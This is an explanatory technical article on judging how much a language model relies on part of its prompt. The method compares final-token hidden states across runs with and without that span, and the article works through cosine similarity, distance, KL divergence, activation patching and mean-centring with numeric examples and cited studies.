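# Measuring a language model's dependence on part of its prompt by comparing hidden states with and without it

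## What is compared, and how a span reaches the final token

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text, called the prompt, continues. The prompt often combines pieces from different sources, such as a developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a document fetched by a search tool, earlier turns of a conversation, and the user's question. People who build or audit such a system will eventually ask how much one of these pieces matters, for example whether the fetched document shaped the answer or the model would have given the same answer from its training alone.

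One way to measure how much a language model depends on part of its prompt is to run it on the original prompt and on a copy without that part, then compare the vectors the network computes in each run. The part under study is the span, and removing or altering it is the ablation. The more the vectors at the end of the prompt change, the more the span influenced them. The comparison takes only two runs and no training, but it requires access to the model's internals.

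People usually want to know whether the model relies on the span, meaning that its output depends on the span's content. A moved vector is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because vectors can also move for other reasons, such as the span's length. To see why, we need to know what these vectors are and how text affects them.

### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector for each, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (36 of them in Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model). Each layer has two parts, an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each part computes a new vector for every token and adds it to the one already there. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in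 Large Language Models*, write the update for one token as a sum, which in simplified notation is

h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + f_l

Here h_l is the hidden state (that token's vector after layer l), a_l is the attention output, and f_l is the feed-forward output. The layer adds a_l first, and the feed-forward block takes the sum h_(l−1) + a_l as its input, so f_l depends on a_l.

The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual picture of it as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but which every block reads from and writes back to by addition. The paper notes that information a block writes into the stream stays there unless a later block removes it, and that much of a token's stream may hold information about other tokens. The hidden state at the end of a prompt can therefore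 hold a lot of information about earlier tokens as well as the last one.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) give an example of this addition in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. They gave GPT-2 Medium, a small 24-layer model, a prompt asking for the capital of Poland, and converted the last token's hidden state into a word after each layer. For several late layers, the state decoded to "Poland". After one layer added its feed-forward output, the state decoded to "Warsaw" through the remaining layers. Some researchers compare f_l between the two runs instead of h_l, because it isolates what a single layer contributes.

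After the last layer L, the model normalises h_L, multiplies it by a matrix with one row per vocabulary item, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token. Some recent designs do not use the plain sum in the formula above. In *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026), for example, each block reads a weighted selection of all earlier outputs, so "the hidden state at layer l" must be redefined for such a model.

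### Why the final token, and how a span gets there

Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so its hidden state can't depend on later ones. The final token is therefore the only one whose hidden state can depend on the whole prompt, and its last-layer state produces the prediction. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, use the final position to represent an entire prompt for the same reason.

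The feed-forward block and normalisation work on each token separately, and only attention carries information from one token to another. *Thinking Outside the Box* (DeLise and Cromelin, 2026) and *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) both build on this point. An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel. For a given token, each head assigns a weight to every token it can attend to, with the weights summing to 1, and computes a weighted average of vectors derived from those tokens. The heads' results together make up a_l.

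Information from a span can reach the final token in two ways. The final token can attend to the span directly, or it can attend to a token in between that took in information from the span in an earlier layer. Only the direct route exists in the first layer, because the tokens in between are still represented by their embeddings, which contain no information from the span. The number of possible indirect routes grows in later layers.

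Xu and colleagues proved that, to first order, a small change to a span has no effect on a later token when no chain of attention links the two. They study placeholders, the slots in a prompt template that a program fills with text. In Qwen3-8B, they estimated that a median of 71% of the effect of removing a placeholder passed directly to the positions that generate the answer, and the rest passed through tokens in between.

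That remainder can be enough on its own for a model to answer correctly. DeLise and Cromelin hid a secret code in filler text and let five models process the prompt while keeping stored vectors for only the 512 most recent tokens. They placed the code so that its own vectors had just been discarded when the model had to pick it from four candidates, where guessing would score 25%. Muse Glimmer 30B scored 100%, Mistral 7B 97% and Llama 3.1 8B 82%, while two smaller Qwen models scored 47% and 32%. In the successful cases the information must have survived in the vectors of later tokens, although the experiment does not show which ones. The result is also relevant to models that limit some layers to a sliding window of recent tokens by design, because the final token cannot attend directly to a distant span in those layers.

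Xu and colleagues give reasons to be cautious about skipping the second run and measuring only how much attention the span gets. An attention head can put nearly all its weight on a span and still write nothing useful, or another head can cancel its contribution. They also built a toy case in which a span gets almost no attention, yet replacing it with different text would flip the output. Their own tool uses attention, but it needs labelled examples to learn which heads' attention correlates with actual use of the span.

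Attention weights also complicate the two-run comparison. They sum to 1, so deleting a span increases the weights on the remaining tokens. If a first-layer head gave the span a weight of 0.1, deletion multiplies every other weight by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. This shifts the final token's state a little even if the span contained nothing useful. Since almost any deletion changes the state, a small change alone doesn't show that the model depends on the span's content.

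In models that mix attention with state-space layers, such as the Mamba family, information does not move between tokens only through attention. A state-space layer also carries a running memory along the text. Xu and colleagues show that a token in such a layer can weaken the memory of everything before it without passing any of its own content to later tokens. The two-run comparison still works on these models.

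### The procedure

1. Choose the span. It should end before the final token, so that both prompts finish on the same token.
2. Choose the ablation.
3. Run the same model on the original prompt and on the ablated one.
4. Record the final token's hidden state after every layer, giving h_l for the original and h'_l for the ablated prompt.
5. At each layer compute the cosine similarity S_l = cos(h_l, h'_l), which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The state change is 1 − S_l.
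6. Repeat over many prompts and average layer by layer, keeping the spread as well as the mean.

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It ignores their length. This is convenient because hidden states grow longer from layer to layer (Schulte and Rügamer measured this in three models), and a plain distance would grow with them. But an ablation that halved a vector without turning it would leave the cosine at 1, so the comparison would miss the change.

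If the same content appears twice in the prompt, removing one copy may leave the answer unchanged, so the span looks irrelevant even though the answer depends on its content. Xu and colleagues tested this with text they had duplicated. They scored each method by how well it separated spans that the output used from spans that it did not, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Removing one span at a time and observing the output scored between 54.0 and 68.8 across their models. The remedy is to find every copy and treat them together as one span.

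For the second step there are five common choices:

- Deletion cuts the span out and closes the gap.
- Truncation drops everything before a chosen point and keeps only the end of the prompt.
- Shuffling keeps the span's words but scrambles their order.
- Replacement puts other text in the span's place, ideally of the same length in tokens.
- Blocking leaves the prompt as it is and stops attention from reading the span inside the model.

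These changes test different things. Shuffling the text tests whether its order matters, while deleting it tests whether the text matters at all. Most of these changes also give the model input unlike anything in its training, which can affect it independently of any lost information.

O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, separated those two effects. They trained separate models on ablated text, so that its form was familiar, and measured how much predictive information the ablation removed. Deleting everything except nouns and verbs from the earlier context removed only 13% of the usable information for the 256 tokens that followed. Predictions worsened much more when they applied similar word deletions only at test time. The two-run comparison always removes text only at test time, so some of any state change it finds will be the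 model's reaction to odd text, and the cosine can't separate that part out.

### The comparison in use

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, followed almost exactly these steps, but they were studying how models sometimes give the right answer to a damaged prompt. In their cleanest setting, they trained a ten-layer transformer without feed-forward blocks to continue number sequences. They altered some of the numbers in ways that left the correct continuation unchanged, then compared the final token's state with its state in the undamaged sequence. The cosine similarity stayed near 0.95 throughout the layers when the model still answered correctly, but fell to about 0.40 by the last layer when it failed.

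The gap between failures and successes was much narrower in real language models, which made the cosine a weaker guide to whether the answer survives. Garg and Beck tested five models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on science questions, common-sense questions and reading comprehension. They deleted words, replaced them with function words, misspelled them or inserted irrelevant sentences. In the reading task, deletion and replacement still separated the failures from the successes in late layers. Elsewhere the two groups often stayed close together, and a simple classifier given the whole vector predicted success better than the cosine did.

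Garg and Beck also trained a separate classifier to tell altered prompts from intact ones, and it was almost always right from the earliest layers on. The final token's state therefore reflected the alteration in nearly every case, including the many in which the model still answered correctly. This is probably the clearest demonstration that the state can change without a change in the output.

### A check at the bottom and a baseline for the rest

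Before the first layer, the final token's vector should be the same in both runs, because the token is the same. In models with rotary position encoding, now the common choice, the starting vector is the token's embedding, as *Curved Inference* (2025) sets out, and position enters only in attention. The similarity at the embedding must then be exactly 1, and any other value points to a bug, most likely a comparison of the wrong tokens.

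Older designs such as GPT-2 add a learned vector for each absolute position to the token embedding. *Topological Steering* (2026) describes this general form, in which token and position together make up the initial state. If deletion moves the final token from position 500 to position 400, its initial vector changes, and this alone lowers the similarity below 1 before the span has any effect. Replacing the span with text of equal length avoids the problem. O'Connor and Andreas inserted padding tokens at the start of the context for the same purpose. Rotary models are partly affected too, because their attention depends on relative distance and deletion brings the text before the span closer to the final token.

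A second check, which needs no extra model runs, is to compare the hidden states of the tokens before the span. These tokens cannot attend to the span, so if they keep their positions, their hidden states should match in both runs at every layer, up to rounding.

Above the embedding, raw cosine similarity is hard to interpret because hidden states tend to crowd into a narrow cone, so even states from unrelated prompts point in similar directions. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) warns that this effect, called anisotropy, lets shared directions rather than meaning drive the cosine. Its strength depends heavily on the model. Schulte and Rügamer took 10,000 prompts from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and averaged the cosine similarity between the final-token states of different prompts. The average was around 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and around 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B.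 These averages varied little across layers, except at the last one, where a final normalisation alters the vectors drastically.

Suppose an ablation lowers the similarity to 0.85. In Llama, this is less than a fifth of the way from identical (1) to unrelated (0.2), but in Pythia it is three quarters of the way, so the same number would support opposite conclusions about the span. Subtracting the average vector before taking the cosine is one correction, but one should at least report the similarity for unrelated prompts beside the result.

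That baseline only shows how similar the hidden states are for unrelated texts. The original and ablated prompts share most of their text and their final token, so their states should be more similar than those of two random Wikipedia extracts, whatever the span contains. A control ablation is therefore also needed, in which the same amount of text is removed from a part of the prompt that should not matter. Only a change in the state larger than the control's could reflect the influence of the span's content.

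### From hidden state to output

The comparisons so far don't measure how the model's answer changes. One way to measure this is to compare the next-token probabilities of the two runs with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum, over all tokens, of P(token) × log(P(token)/Q(token)). It is zero when the two distributions are the same and has no upper limit. If the original run gives two candidate answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the ablated run gives them 0.5 each, the divergence from the first to the second is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. In the other direction it is about 0.51, so a report has to state the direction used.

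KL divergence shows that the output changed, but it does not locate the cause. Activation patching tests whether a particular hidden state can produce the change. The researcher copies a hidden state from one run into another at a chosen layer and token, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and checks whether the output moves towards that of the first run. *PatchLens* (2026) uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in" as an example. If copying a state from the first run into the second shifts the prediction from Rome towards Paris, that state was sufficient to produce the shift. For an ablation, the researcher copies the final token's state from the original run into the ablated run and checks whether this restores the original answer. The result is informative only at earlier layers, because the final token's state at the last layer fully determines the prediction,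 so copying it always restores the answer.

Garg and Beck used patching to follow the effect of damaged text through their ten-layer model. In the first layer, restoring the state of an altered token had about 20 times the effect of restoring an unaltered one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring unaltered tokens had the larger effect, and in the late layers nearly all of the effect was at the final token. The pretrained models showed the same shift, at depths that varied with the task. This fits with information leaving a span early and reaching the end partly through the tokens in between. But patching at individual positions needs two prompts that line up token by token, so in the pretrained models Garg and Beck could apply it only to replaced and misspelled words, not to deletions.

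## Residual stream or feed-forward output: a worked calculation

The procedure above compares residual streams, but a researcher could equally compare feed-forward outputs. This choice can determine whether the span appears to have almost no effect or a very large one, even for the same prompt and ablation.

Three coordinates are enough to show this, though real hidden states have thousands. Suppose the final token's residual stream is (10, 0, 0) when it reaches a feed-forward block, both with and without the span in the prompt. The block then adds (0, 2, 0) with the span and (0, 0, 2) without it.

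The two feed-forward outputs are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0. After the addition, the residual streams are (10, 2, 0) and (10, 0, 2). Their dot product is 100 and each has length √104, so their cosine similarity is 100/104, or about 0.96. Measured as 1 minus cosine similarity, the change is 1 for the feed-forward outputs, the same as for unrelated directions, and about 0.04 for the residual streams.

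Both cosines are correct. The two vectors differ by (0, 2, −2), a distance of 2.83, whether we compare residual streams or feed-forward outputs. The cosines differ only because the residual streams also contain the shared 10, which keeps them pointing in almost the same direction.

### What the sum carries over

If the two residual streams share a vector of length c, each run adds its own vector of length d, and all three vectors are perpendicular to each other, the cosine between the streams is c²/(c² + d²). With d = 2, it is 0.86 for c = 5, 0.96 for c = 10 and 0.99 for c = 20. Hidden states grow longer with depth, so an addition of fixed size changes the cosine less in later layers. A similarity that rises back towards 1 in the last layers may therefore reflect a longer shared part, even if the runs differ as much as before.

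Trained models carry much of the hidden state over from one layer to the next. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) compared each layer's hidden state with the next layer's and found similarities above 95% in a run of late layers. The paper calls these layers idle, on the grounds that they contribute little new information. The layer in the example changes the hidden state from (10, 0, 0) to (10, 2, 0), and the cosine similarity between the two is 0.98. It would therefore count as idle, even though it added the entire difference between the two runs.

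The two runs of an ablation always end in the same token, which raises the similarity of their hidden states in early layers whatever the span contained. *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) tested how easily a context's hidden state could be confused with those of other contexts. At the first layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the fraction of alternatives that competed with the right match was 0.364 when they ended in the same token as the context and 0.058 when they ended in a different one.

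The residual stream also carries differences forward. Suppose the next feed-forward block adds (0, 0, 3) in both runs. Its outputs are identical, so their cosine is 1. The residual streams become (10, 2, 3) and (10, 0, 5), with cosine 0.97, because the earlier difference is still there. The residual-stream cosine therefore measures how far apart the runs are by a given depth, including at the end of the network. Finding the layers that responded to the span requires the feed-forward cosine, which measures whether a single block acted differently.

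### Where the feed-forward difference comes from

The example so far doesn't explain why the feed-forward block's output differs between the two runs. The block is a fixed function of one token's vector, so it would have produced the same output twice if it had received exactly (10, 0, 0) in both runs. Its input must already have differed, and that difference must have come through attention, because only attention brings in information from other tokens.

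Suppose, then, that attention first wrote (0, 0.1, 0) with the span and (0, 0, 0.1) without it. The feed-forward block turned that small difference into a large one. Comparing the runs at each step gives:

| Vector compared | With the span | Without the span | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | (0, 0.1, 0) | (0, 0, 0.1) | 0 | 0.14 |
| Feed-forward input | (10, 0.1, 0) | (10, 0, 0.1) | 0.9999 | 0.14 |
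| Feed-forward output | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 2) | 0 | 2.83 |
| Residual stream after the layer | (10, 2.1, 0) | (10, 0, 2.1) | 0.96 | 2.97 |

The cosine goes from 0 to almost 1 and back to 0 within a single layer. The distances show more clearly that the feed-forward block receives a small difference and enlarges it twentyfold.

A low feed-forward cosine at some layer therefore doesn't mean that the layer fetched anything from the span. Attention may have brought the difference in at that layer or at any earlier one. To find out where it entered, one has to look at the attention outputs. (The later examples leave out the 0.1 to keep the numbers simple.)

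### Differences that the next layer removes

The next layer may also cancel a difference in feed-forward output. If that layer adds (0, −2, 0) with the span and (0, 0, −2) without it, both residual streams return to (10, 0, 0). The feed-forward cosine would be 0 at both layers, even though the residual streams end up identical.

Trained models often do a partial version of this. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each whole layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds, over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, the two additions tended to oppose each other, with an average cosine of about −0.2 and values as low as −0.4. If both additions have the same length, a cosine of −0.2 means that the next layer cancels a fifth of what the previous one added. GPT-2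 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the effect.

The feed-forward blocks seem to do most of the reversing, since their outputs oppose those of both the preceding feed-forward block and the preceding attention block. Patrawala and colleagues found that, in the directions where a layer had written most strongly, the next layer tended either to cancel the addition almost completely or to reinforce it by about half. They suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones, although they did not test this explanation directly.

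They counted a correction whenever the cosine between adjacent additions fell below −0.1, and found about one more correction per token for every 1,000 tokens of preceding text. Deleting a long span may therefore change how the layers interact simply by shortening the prompt. The count also varied by token, averaging 12.4 for a newline and 7.6 for the word "sustainability" in Llama 3.1 8B. Many prompt templates end in a newline or a similar formatting token, so an individual layer's output at the final token is often an especially poor indicator of what remains in the residual stream.

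Their paper also gives a sense of scale for feed-forward cosines. Two random vectors with 4,096 coordinates have an average cosine of 0, with a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.2 between the feed-forward outputs of two runs is therefore far higher than random directions would produce, though it may look like almost total change. But trained layers do not write in random directions, so the useful baseline is again the cosine for unrelated prompts at the same layer.

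### Can one ignore length?

The best argument for ignoring length, as cosine similarity does, is that length has little effect on the model's own blocks. The model normalises the residual stream before each attention or feed-forward block. The common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The vectors (20, 4, 0) and (10, 2, 0) therefore give a block the same input.

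Experiments partly support this. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained simple classifiers to recognise truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from the hidden states of seven models. Classifiers given only the vector's direction did about as well as those given the whole vector, while those given only its length did little better than chance. Dunefsky and Cohan (2024), in *Observable Propagation*, computed which directions in the hidden state drive particular predictions, once with normalisation and once ignoring it. The cosine similarity between the two versions was never below 0.998.

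Dividing a vector by a single number keeps its direction, but the gains can change it because they multiply each coordinate by a different number. Suppose the residual streams are (10, 2, 0) and (10, 0, 2), and the gains are 0.1, 1 and 1. The streams point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.96. Apart from a common factor, the next block receives (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2), whose cosine is only 0.2.

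This case is realistic. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) describes models in which the same few coordinates are very large for almost every token. These coordinates set the scale for the normalisation, and the model shrinks them right afterwards. They can dominate the cosine between raw residual stream vectors while having little direct effect on the next block. One remedy is to compare the vectors after normalisation and gains, as the block receives them. Subtracting the average state over many prompts would also remove much of the shared part.

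A difference in length at one layer can also become a difference in direction at the next. Suppose one run has (10, 2, 0) and the other has (20, 4, 0), so their cosine is 1. The next block receives the same input in both runs and adds the same (0, 0, 2). The resulting vectors, (10, 2, 2) and (20, 4, 2), have a cosine of 0.995, because the same addition turns a short vector further than a long one. Recording every layer therefore helps somewhat, because a difference in length that the cosine misses at one layer can show up at the next.

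The effects of length are not always small. Aparin and Gaintseva also steered the models by pushing their hidden states towards a chosen direction to change the models' behaviour. When they steered hard, lengthening the steered states by 20% without changing their direction reduced perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) by a factor of about 1.8, and the steering worked about as well as before. They also found that the length of the last prompt token's state varied much more from prompt to prompt in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen, so a cosine leaves out more in Gemma.

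Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, compared direction and length more directly. They moved hidden states in the middle layers of Pythia-410M by the same distance, either by rotating them or by changing their length. At the smallest distance, rotating them raised the prediction loss by 0.368 and changing their length raised it by 0.009, a ratio of about 43. At the largest distance, the ratio was only 1.4.

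In other results from the same paper, however, changing the length of the states did more harm than rotating them. On a test of whether the model prefers "the dogs run" to "the dogs runs", a medium-sized change of length cut accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1%, while an equal rotation cut it only to 87.9%. In TinyLlama, which uses RMSNorm rather than Pythia's older form of normalisation, small changes of length raised the loss about five times as much as small rotations. TinyLlama is only one small model, but most current open models use RMSNorm, so the Pythia result is weak support for ignoring length in them. Vardhan and Teja also rotated the states in random directions, whereas an ablation moves them in particular ones.

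The argument from normalisation doesn't apply in the same way to feed-forward outputs, because normalisation comes before the block and the usual design adds the block's output to the stream at its actual size. Suppose the output is (0, 2, 0) with the span and (0, 0.2, 0) without it. The cosine is 1, although the ablation removed nine tenths of the contribution. The residual streams, (10, 2, 0) and (10, 0.2, 0), have a cosine of 0.984, so in this example the change affects the residual-stream cosine but not the feed-forward one. A comparison of feed-forward outputs should also include the ratio of their lengths.

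### Cosine against distance in a prediction task

The L2 distance, or straight-line distance between two vectors, depends on both their direction and length. In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, Furuya and Tanimura (2026) compared it with cosine for telling from a model's hidden states whether its answer is correct. They measured how much the state changed from one generated token to the next and from one layer to the next, then averaged over the whole answer. They did not ablate prompts.

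Furuya and Tanimura scored each measure by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. In the Qwen3 models, which reason at length before answering, distance between successive tokens scored higher than cosine on all five sets of questions. They concluded that the signal lay mainly in how far the state moved and less in its direction alone.

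The comparison is less one-sided than that, because they appear to have scored cosine similarity, which falls as change increases and so should rank answers in the opposite order from distance. An AUROC of 0.17 is far from chance, and reversing the ranking turns it into 0.83. The table gives some of their results for change between successive tokens, with the reversed AUROC added.

| Model and test | Distance | Cosine similarity | Cosine, reversed |
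|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-4B, harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-4B, graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| gpt-oss-20b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

After the reversal, distance still has a modest advantage for Qwen3-4B on the two harder tests, and the two measures are level on school mathematics. The last three rows are the exceptions in which cosine similarity scored higher as published. In those rows, correct answers went with smaller changes by both measures. A larger change in the hidden state may therefore not always have the same meaning, since it went with correct answers in one model and wrong ones in another.

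The study supports recording distance alongside cosine, since this takes negligible extra computation once the vectors are available. It can't show which measure better detects a span's influence, because it compared only neighbouring tokens or layers within one run.

### From a changed state to a changed answer

If the measurement is sound, a state change clearly larger than the change from a control ablation is evidence that removing the span's content changed the state. No value of the cosine can establish that the changed state also altered the output.

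The reason is that the model's last step computes each word's score, or logit, as the dot product of the final hidden state with that word's row in the output matrix. To compare two candidate answers, we use the difference between their logits. Dunefsky and Cohan point out that this difference is a linear function of the logits. It equals the dot product of the final hidden state with a single vector, the first word's row minus the second word's row. We call this vector the readout.

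Suppose a two-coordinate state is (10, 0.1) with the span and (10, −0.1) without it. The cosine between the two states is 0.9998, so the state change is 0.0002. If the readout for the difference between two candidate answers is (0, 50), the logit differences are +5 with the span and −5 without it. Considering only these two candidates, the model gives the first answer a probability of 99.3% with the span and 0.7% without it, and the KL divergence is 4.93. The model's answer depends almost completely on the span, but most people would dismiss that dependence if they looked only at the cosine.

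If the ablation changes the state from (10, 0, 0.1) to (0, 10, 0.1), the cosine between the two states is 0.0001, so they are almost perpendicular. With the readout (0, 0, 50), both states give a logit difference of +5, so the model gives the same answer with the same probability. This readout uses only the third coordinate, which the ablation didn't change.

Both examples leave out the normalisation that a real model applies before the readout. The states within each pair have the same length, so dividing by that length would scale the logit differences equally in both runs. The exact percentages would depend on the size of the readout, but the first pair would still favour opposite answers and the second pair would still agree.

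Distance does a little better than cosine because it puts an upper bound on the change in the logit difference. That change equals the dot product of the readout with the difference between the states, so it can't exceed the product of those two vectors' lengths. In the first pair, the states are 0.2 apart and the readout has length 50, so the bound is 10. The actual change is also 10, because the state moved exactly along the readout. In the second pair, the states are 14.1 apart, so the bound is 707, but the actual change is 0. The change depends on how far the state moved along the readout, which neither cosine nor distance measures.

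The result for the second pair covers only two candidate words, and a real vocabulary has tens of thousands or more. A state that turned by almost 90 degrees would very probably change the scores of some other words. Whether the model "gives the same answer" therefore depends on which outputs the researcher compares, so it helps to choose them before looking at the hidden states.

The distance is even harder to interpret at earlier layers, because the remaining layers can cancel or enlarge a difference. Vardhan and Teja rotated the hidden states of Pythia-410M or changed their length, and stopped doing so at layer 15. By the last layer, the displacement from rotation had grown from 35.9 to 123.8, and the displacement from changes of length had grown from 12.7 to 38.9.

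*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) shows that two separately trained models can have almost the same output probabilities but very different internal representations. For simplified networks without nonlinear steps, *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) finds that function and hidden representation can each change without the other. An ablation is more constrained because both runs use the same weights, so identical last-layer states must produce identical outputs. When the states differ, however, their degree of similarity does not determine how similar the outputs are.

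Some measurements on trained models suggest that the connection is loose in practice. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed parts of two small models that combine attention with other ways of passing information along the text. They compared the resulting loss of accuracy with how much the layer normally changed the hidden state, relative to the state's length. The correlation was 0.547 in one model and 0.265 in the other, so the size of the change accounted for about 30% and 7% of the variation in accuracy loss. The figures could be quite different for removing parts of a prompt rather than parts of the network.

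### Comparing several components at once

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared attention outputs, feed-forward inputs and feed-forward outputs. They gave GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B multi-hop questions, which require a model to combine several facts, such as finding a book's author and then the author's country of birth. They also gave the models the single-fact questions that make up each multi-hop question, and measured how similar the hidden vectors for the two kinds were at each layer. Their method is related to the ablation method, but they did not remove any text from a prompt.

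In all three components, the multi-hop question's vectors at the token naming the subject resembled those for the first fact in earlier layers and shifted towards those for subsequent facts in later layers. At the final token, Liu and colleagues compared questions the model got right with ones it got wrong despite knowing each fact. The gap in similarity between the two groups widened for facts further along the chain, again in all three components.

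This agreement supports conclusions about trends, but some of it is expected because the attention output is part of the feed-forward input, which determines the feed-forward output. The values also aren't interchangeable. In the worked example, the same three vectors had cosines of 0, 0.9999 and 0, so a threshold chosen for one component would be useless for another. Liu and colleagues compared only vectors from the same layer, since similarities across layers were much weaker.

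They treated the similarities as supplementary evidence and tested the effect on the answer separately. They ran each question with noise added to the subject's embedding, then copied single vectors from that noisy run into a normal run and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, replacing early-layer vectors at the last few tokens lowered the probability more than replacing those at the subject, particularly for longer chains of facts. In Llama 3 8B, the last tokens mattered much less than the subject.

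## Cutting a prompt down to its last few tokens

*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, made early use of the comparison. It examined how Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 32 layers, recalls which sport an athlete plays. A name such as "Michael Jordan" takes up at least two tokens, none of which identifies the athlete alone. The team found that the first two layers combine the name's tokens at the position of the last one, and that feed-forward blocks in the next few layers turn the result into facts about the person.

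When Google DeepMind's researchers gave the model only a start token and the name, they could still read the sport from its early layers with little loss of accuracy. This suggested a broader hypothesis that, for every kind of token, the first 10–20% of layers mainly process nearby text, and later layers bring in text from more than about ten tokens back.

If so, cutting a long prompt down to its last few tokens should leave the final token's state almost unchanged in early layers and change it in later ones. The team sampled tokens from passages in the Pile, a large text collection that Pythia was trained on, and recorded their hidden states in full context. They then ran the same tokens with only zero to nine of the preceding tokens and compared the states layer by layer. Any token in a passage can serve as the final token of the text up to that point, because tokens cannot attend to later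 ones.

### Subtracting the average state

Before taking the cosine, the team subtracted the average hidden state across all tokens from both vectors. This mean-centring removes the direction that nearly all states share.

The residual streams from the earlier worked example, (10, 2, 0) and (10, 0, 2), have a cosine of 0.96. If the average state over a large sample of text is (9, 0, 0), centring subtracts it from both and leaves (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2). Their dot product is 1 and each has length √5, so their cosine is 1/5, or 0.20. Most of the 10 they shared was common to all text, so it wasn't evidence that these two states were particularly similar.

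The centred cosine depends heavily on the average subtracted. With an average of (8, 0, 0) it would be 0.50, and with (10, 0, 0) it would be 0. Centred cosines are therefore hard to compare between studies that took their averages from different text.

The average also has to come from a wider sample than the two states being compared. Their own average is (10, 1, 1), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1, −1) and (0, −1, 1), which have a cosine of −1. The same is true of any two different vectors a and b, however similar they are, because subtracting their average leaves (a − b)/2 and (b − a)/2. Small samples have a weaker form of this problem. If n states centred on their own average have equal lengths, the average cosine between pairs of them is −1/(n − 1), which is about −0.11 for ten states and −0.001 for a thousand.

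(Some researchers leave the states alone and instead subtract the typical cosine between unrelated prompts from the result.)

### Similarity falls over the first ten layers

Nanda and colleagues found the highest similarities in the early layers, as they had predicted. After the first layer (layer 0), the centred cosine was above 0.9 but often below 0.95. It fell gradually until about layer 10, then roughly levelled off before rising at the last layer. Even with ten tokens of context, it was usually not close to 1. They concluded that early layers only partly specialise in nearby text, since some distant text already affects the state after layer 0.

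Both runs end in the same token, however, and this alone could keep their early states similar. To test this, the team kept only the current token and a start token. The similarity was then much lower than with five tokens, even after layer 0, so nearby tokens must have contributed a good deal in that layer.

The control is less informative about layers 1 to 10. Suppose the state after layer 0 has a squared length of 10, of which 9.5 is the same in both runs. Each later layer adds a squared length of 1, of which 0.7 is the same. In each case, the rest is perpendicular between the runs. If the additions are also perpendicular to each other and to the layer 0 state, the cosine is 0.95 after layer 0 and (9.5 + 7)/(10 + 10), or about 0.83, ten layers later. The curve falls smoothly even though those ten layers all depend equally on distant text. Truncation also shortens the prompt, and without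 a control of the same length, we can't tell how much of the fall comes from that.

The team guessed that the rise at the last layer happens because a token's state has two uses. It predicts the next token, which often needs only the last few words, and it holds information for later tokens to attend to, which may depend on more distant text. By the end of the network only the first use remains, so the model could discard the information held for later tokens. The team was surprised that the rise came only at the last layer, because they had expected the last several layers to work only on predicting the next token.

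These results are medians, and the full distribution had a long tail of low values. The team sorted the tokens into groups to see which ones produced the tail. With ten tokens of context, full stops, commas and newlines had much lower similarities than other tokens after layer 0. Similarities were also low for common words such as "and", "of" and "they", but extremely high for the remaining alphabetic tokens, which include fragments of longer words.

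One explanation is that a fragment such as "ality" means little until the model has joined it to the tokens just before it, but the model can start relating a comma or an "and" to distant text immediately. The team also suggested that commas may hold a summary of their clause, which can be longer than ten tokens, and that pronouns may hold information about a person named much earlier. They did not test these explanations separately. Because of the differences between tokens, an average over all of them could be quite misleading for a prompt that ends in a newline or a full stop.

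### What a cosine of 0.9 means

Nanda and colleagues found it hard to say how much damage a cosine of 0.9 represents, and suggested squaring it. They reasoned that if a state held 100 independent pieces of information, a cosine of 0.9 would suggest that about 81 were shared.

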